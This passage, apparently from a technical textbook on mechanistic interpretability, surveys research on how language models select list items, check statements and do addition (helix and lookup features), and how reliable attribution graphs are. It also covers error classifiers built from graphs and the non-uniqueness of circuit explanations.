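When the possible answers are already in the prompt, a model can choose among them by attention alone. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that contain a list and a request for an item of a given type, such as the fruit. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a small set of middle-layer heads attends from the end of the prompt to the matching item. The query at the last position encodes something like the test "is this a fruit?", and each item's key encodes what the item is.

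To test this, they took the queries from a prompt about fruit and inserted them into one that asked for a vehicle in a different list. If the queries really hold the category, the model should now pick the fruit in the new list. The researchers chose the heads using object categories, then tried the same heads on other kinds of question:

| The question asks for | Model picked the item matching the inserted query |
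|---|---|
| A type of object | 86% |
| A person with a given profession | 84% |
| A landmark in a given country | 58% |
| A person of a given nationality | 50% |
| A word that rhymes | 4% |

The heads therefore handle many categories based on meaning but not those based on sound. The success rate stayed near 80 per cent with seven wrong items in the list. These figures cover only examples that the model answered correctly beforehand.

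The swap worked poorly when the question came before the list. In that order, the model can check each item against the category as it processes the list and store the result with the item. An attribution graph could show that result as a feature. When the question comes last, as it usually does, the category is in the attention query, so finding it would require QK attributions.

### Checking a property without producing it

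To complete "strawberry:" with "red", the model has to select one colour from everything it could write. A yes-or-no question supplies the colour, so the model can use a different method. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red".

The researchers expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of the first step. In the "yellow" graph, a feature for plausible properties of things led to "correct answer" features. In the "red" graph, a feature for discordant statements led to features for false statements. Both paths started from fairly similar features at the word "banana", so the features alone didn't explain why the answers differed.

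The difference lay in the attention heads. Concordance heads carried the information in the "yellow" case and discordance heads in the "red" case. Colour features on the query side interacted with banana features on the key side:

| Pair | Concordance heads' score | Discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raised | Lowered |
| Red and banana | Lowered | Raised |

These heads compute roughly whether two things go together. Their weights are evidence of this even without any features. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. A matrix with positive eigenvalues tends to give a high score to two vectors that point in similar directions, and one with negative eigenvalues tends to give them a low score.

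To test this account, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No" at moderate intervention strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads required a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear conflict is enough to reject it. Similarly, people can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 because the answer is far too large, without calculating the product.

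The same heads helped with arithmetic. When the model was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, it attended from "23" to "5". Features for numbers five apart raised the concordance heads' score for "5", and lowered the score when "6" replaced "5" in the question. Again, there was no clear sign that the model had first calculated the sum.

The researchers call their conclusion preliminary, and the model may compute "yellow" internally even though they found no clear evidence of it. The evidence for the heads' role also comes from only a few prompts. But if the model does use different circuits to check an answer and to produce one, a correct "Yes" about bananas is weak evidence of how it would complete "banana:" in a list of colours. For the same reason, asking whether Copenhagen is to Denmark as Zagreb is to Croatia would be a weak test of how the model completes that analogy.

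## From one prompt to a general account

An attribution graph records one run of a model on one prompt. Its attention patterns, normalisation divisors and error nodes come from that prompt, and it leaves out every feature that was inactive on it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, compare it to an execution trace, the log of steps a program took on one input. A trace of a sorting program given the list 3, 1, 2 would show which numbers changed places, but not the rule for swapping them or what the program does with a list already in order.

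Ameisen and colleagues would like a description whose units and connections hold for every input, but they acknowledge that their graphs are valid only locally. Addition is a good test of how far researchers can generalize beyond one prompt, because they can run a model on every sum in a given range.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the answer:

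- Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5.
- Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a less precise lookup feature, which activates a feature for sums near 92.

A third path has a precision between these two. The paths then join to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers suppressed the rough-size features for either number, the rough path weakened but the last-digit path did not. This complements the earlier experiment, in which they suppressed a last digit.

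The model needs the lookup step between the two numbers and a general feature for their sum. Before its threshold applies, a feature only adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second. Suppose one feature could detect a sum of 5 directly, so that it was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two pre-activations would total more than twice the threshold. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so their pre-activations would have the same total, and at least one would be above the threshold. The feature would therefore also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

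To generalize beyond the prompt 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", and the new plots show many of the same heuristics. The attribution graphs also show how these heuristics are connected.

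The lookup feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45.

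The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. It completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as an answer, but they also feed into later features that multiply the sum by 3. Lindsey and colleagues found most of these cases by reading texts that activate the feature, so the cases show that the model reuses this part of its circuit, but not how much of its everyday arithmetic depends on it.

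### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers instead of from features. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 10,000 sums and modelled the residual stream vector for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. This gives nine values, which the matrix C converts into a vector in the residual stream. The first value grows steadily with the number, and each pair of the others goes round a circle, so together they form a kind of helix.

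A model can add numbers in this form by adding angles, much as a person adds hours on a clock:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a little noise leaves only a rough estimate of the sum. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

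To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21 on average. Inserting the model's actual vector raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. The fit was less successful on some other tasks, such as integer division, so the model probably represents numbers with more than the helix.

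They also worked out roughly where the addition happens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. But the researchers could not isolate the calculation that combines the angles. They suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and they warn that this "Clock" method may be one of several that a model uses at once.

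Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary, and they do mostly fit together. The period-10 circle corresponds to the last-digit path and the period-100 circle to the rough-size path. Some important transcoder features also have activity plots like those of neurons in the helix study. But features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, don't have a simple periodic description.

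The studies also used different models, which may add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, for models trained from scratch to add, several strategies work when the answer is a single token. In that case, the representation a model learned depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights. To compare the findings directly, researchers could remove the period-10 part of the helix in one model and check whether the last-digit features in a transcoder for that model disappear.

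### How features can break up a curve

A transcoder may represent one smooth structure as many separate features. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear example when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

A crosscoder, a close relative of the transcoder, yielded ten features for the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. But the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. About two neighbouring features are active at a time. As one weakens and the next strengthens, their sum moves along the curve, with a slight kink near each feature.

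The model next compares the count with the width of the line, and the two descriptions explain this step differently. The feature description needs many connections between pairs of ranges. In the geometric description, an attention head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other at a particular offset, which produces a high attention score when the line is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the feature description a "complexity tax".

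Interventions support the geometric description. When the researchers replaced only the six-dimensional part of the vectors with the average for another count, the model's prediction of where to break the line changed. The features were still useful, because the researchers had made little progress on the task before they used a graph and learned from it which quantities to look for. They could then fit a curve, but fitting one is much harder for a concept that doesn't vary along a known scale.

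Something similar could have happened with addition. The sparsity penalty favours a small number of active features, which could lead a transcoder to divide a circle of last digits into separate endings. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and that some of the roughly periodic ones may be artefacts of the underlying representation.

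### Weights that apply to every prompt

Transcoders also offer a way to describe connections without choosing a prompt. For a source feature s and a later target feature t, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight

V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ)ᵀ e_t

where d_s^ℓ and e_t are the decoder and encoder vectors from the formula for an edge, and the sum covers the layers between the two features. Multiplying V_st by the source's activation gives the part of an attribution edge that stays at one token position and passes through no attention head.

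Interference makes virtual weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. The weight between such a pair can be large without ever affecting the model. For example, many of the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature had no obvious relation to games.

They corrected for this with statistics from ordinary text. One version multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens where the target is active:

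ERA = E[1(a_t > 0) · a_s] · V_st

Here E is an average over all tokens, and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the preferred version gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

TWERA = (E[a_t · a_s] / E[a_t]) · V_st

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. These invented figures for a "say a game name" feature show what the correction does well and where it goes wrong:

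| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activation, weighted by the target's | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on nearly all text | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| Always switches the target off | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The correction rightly removes the unrelated feature. But it also ranks the very common feature first, despite its tiny virtual weight, and removes the feature that suppresses the target. The second mistake is unavoidable with this kind of statistic, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections in the corrected list made more sense, but they report both faults. The correction also ignores everything that passes through attention.

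Restricting the analysis to a narrow task worked better. The researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections were then easy to understand. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This account is much closer to an algorithm than the graph of 36 + 59, because it also covers sums nobody traced individually. However, it still describes the transcoder's weights, and it covers only numbers below 100.

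### Which prompts and models researchers publish

Researchers can check every possible input for only a few tasks, so most general claims about circuits rest on a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they describe them as "existence proofs" and a biased sample. Even in a successful case, they say, the published findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

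The figure of a quarter is hard to use as a success rate because the researchers chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying. The method works best when the important steps pass through MLP layers and have features that a person can name. If the other three-quarters of prompts involve messier computations, the published graphs make the model look more orderly than it is. Ameisen and colleagues also deliberately chose cases in which attention was not the crux, and found their graphs "essentially useless" for many cases in which it was.

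Selection can also affect results within a topic. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the rhyming poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

The main test of the replacement model was also selective. It left out tokens that the original model got wrong, so the 50 per cent agreement rate doesn't measure how well the transcoder imitates the model's mistakes.

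Another limit is that many of the most detailed published circuits come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now more than two years old. Researchers have also drawn graphs for newer open models, including the Qwen3 family. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, traces circuits in Qwen3 models using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each.

### A circuit that researchers already knew

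Tracing a task whose mechanism is already partly known is one way to avoid judging a graph by how satisfying it looks. For example, given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that together lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

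Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares these neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. The team trained one with about 590,000 features and drew a graph for the 1711 prompt. They collected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers, then changed the starting year to see which end years each feature promoted:

| Feature | Starting years that matter | End years it promotes |
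|---|---|---|
| Strongest input to "18" | Little dependence | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| Narrow range | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| Single year | 11 | Around 11 |
| Reversed | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| Parity | Odd years | Even years |

Most of these features relate to comparing or ordering numbers, and the team found them without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. But the features are less tidy than the neurons. The first would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790, and the narrow ones look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. The parity feature also activates on "and" in phrases like "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites more broadly.

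Using a single prompt may explain much of the difference. The 2023 study selected neurons using many prompts, while Goodfire selected features that matter when the year is 1711. A different starting year would probably yield other narrow features. The comparison also includes only each feature's direct effect on the logits, so it can miss effects that pass through later features. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from several prompts might filter out distracting features and reveal a circuit more like the one in the 2023 study.

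### Predicting mistakes from many graphs

Another approach is to collect thousands of graphs and look for statistical differences between them, without interpreting every feature. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) did this for the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They drew a graph for each reasoning step and summarised it with measurements such as the number of active features, their average influence and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step was correct.

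*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to individual lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, the percentage chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 |
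| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 62.6 |
| Python | 79.9 | 51.4 |
| Java | 68.1 | 57.5 |
| C++ | 72.2 | 59.1 |

The alternatives used the model's confidence in its output or measurements of its internal vectors. The graphs contain information that these methods missed, but the classifiers are far from reliable. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps, Zhao and colleagues' classifier also had to flag 37 per cent of the correct steps in the arithmetic problems and 80 per cent in the school problems.

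The classifiers also learned patterns mostly specific to one task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0 on the school problems, below the best alternative, and one trained on the school problems scored 45.8 on logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the lost accuracy. For code, a classifier trained on C++ scored 53.2 on Python. Most of the advantage disappeared when the language changed, although He and colleagues describe the transfer between languages as robust.

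Zhao and colleagues removed the measurements one group at a time to find out which mattered. The false alarm rate for arithmetic rose from 37 to 49 per cent without the statistics on individual features' activation and influence, but only to 39 per cent without the measures of the graph's shape. The graph's shape therefore contributed less than one might expect from a method that looks for structural signs of error.

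In a few cases the researchers traced a mistake to a single feature. In one, the model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), and after correctly adding 5 and 9 it multiplied by 7 too early. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. When they switched it off, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. This is evidence that the feature helped cause that mistake, but one corrected calculation can't show that the classifier's other signals also cause mistakes.

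Both studies depend on the quality of their labels. A program could check the arithmetic and logic exactly, but the code labels came from GPT-4o's assessment of each line, not from running the code. The code classifier may therefore have partly learned to predict which lines GPT-4o would mark as wrong.

### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

Even with many prompts and perfect measurements, there may be no single correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this a problem of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether data can uniquely determine a model's parameters. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One of these networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

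More than one procedure can compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, or only the second. The procedures produce the same outputs but different intermediate results. Interventions on those intermediate results should therefore distinguish the procedures, but in the trained network they often didn't. Méloux and colleagues found that different algorithms passed the intervention tests perfectly, and that each could be located in several places in the network. Many different sub-networks also reproduced the full network's behaviour without error, and a single sub-network could have several valid interpretations.

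A network with only four possible inputs gives an explanation few chances to fail, so the problem could be less severe in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for it in three small language models, using two-step questions such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose middle entity is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the middle entity. This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", while 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12:

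| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preference | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

In many cases, then, separate groups of neurons can each change the answer. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. The result is weaker than the one for XOR, because two groups of neurons that both push the model towards Simba can be redundant parts of one mechanism, so they don't imply two incompatible algorithms.

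Yavuz also shows that comparing a selected group of neurons with random ones can be misleading. In a test on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons their activations from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because those activations were nearly the same on every question. The correct answer's lead depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the country. The swap from Texas to California is therefore a stronger kind of test, because it replaces one piece of content with another and should produce a specific new answer.

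One reply to the identifiability objection is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues consider this pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. They also discuss stricter standards for when people want to understand what the network really does, and the option of requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

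The pragmatic view works well if the competing circuits make the same predictions, but they may not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits produced by different but defensible analytic choices, and reports that they were not functionally interchangeable. Circuit tracing involves many such choices, including the type of transcoder, the pruning threshold and the grouping of features. Changing the type of transcoder alone produced conflicting accounts of whether Gemma had memorised the software licence.
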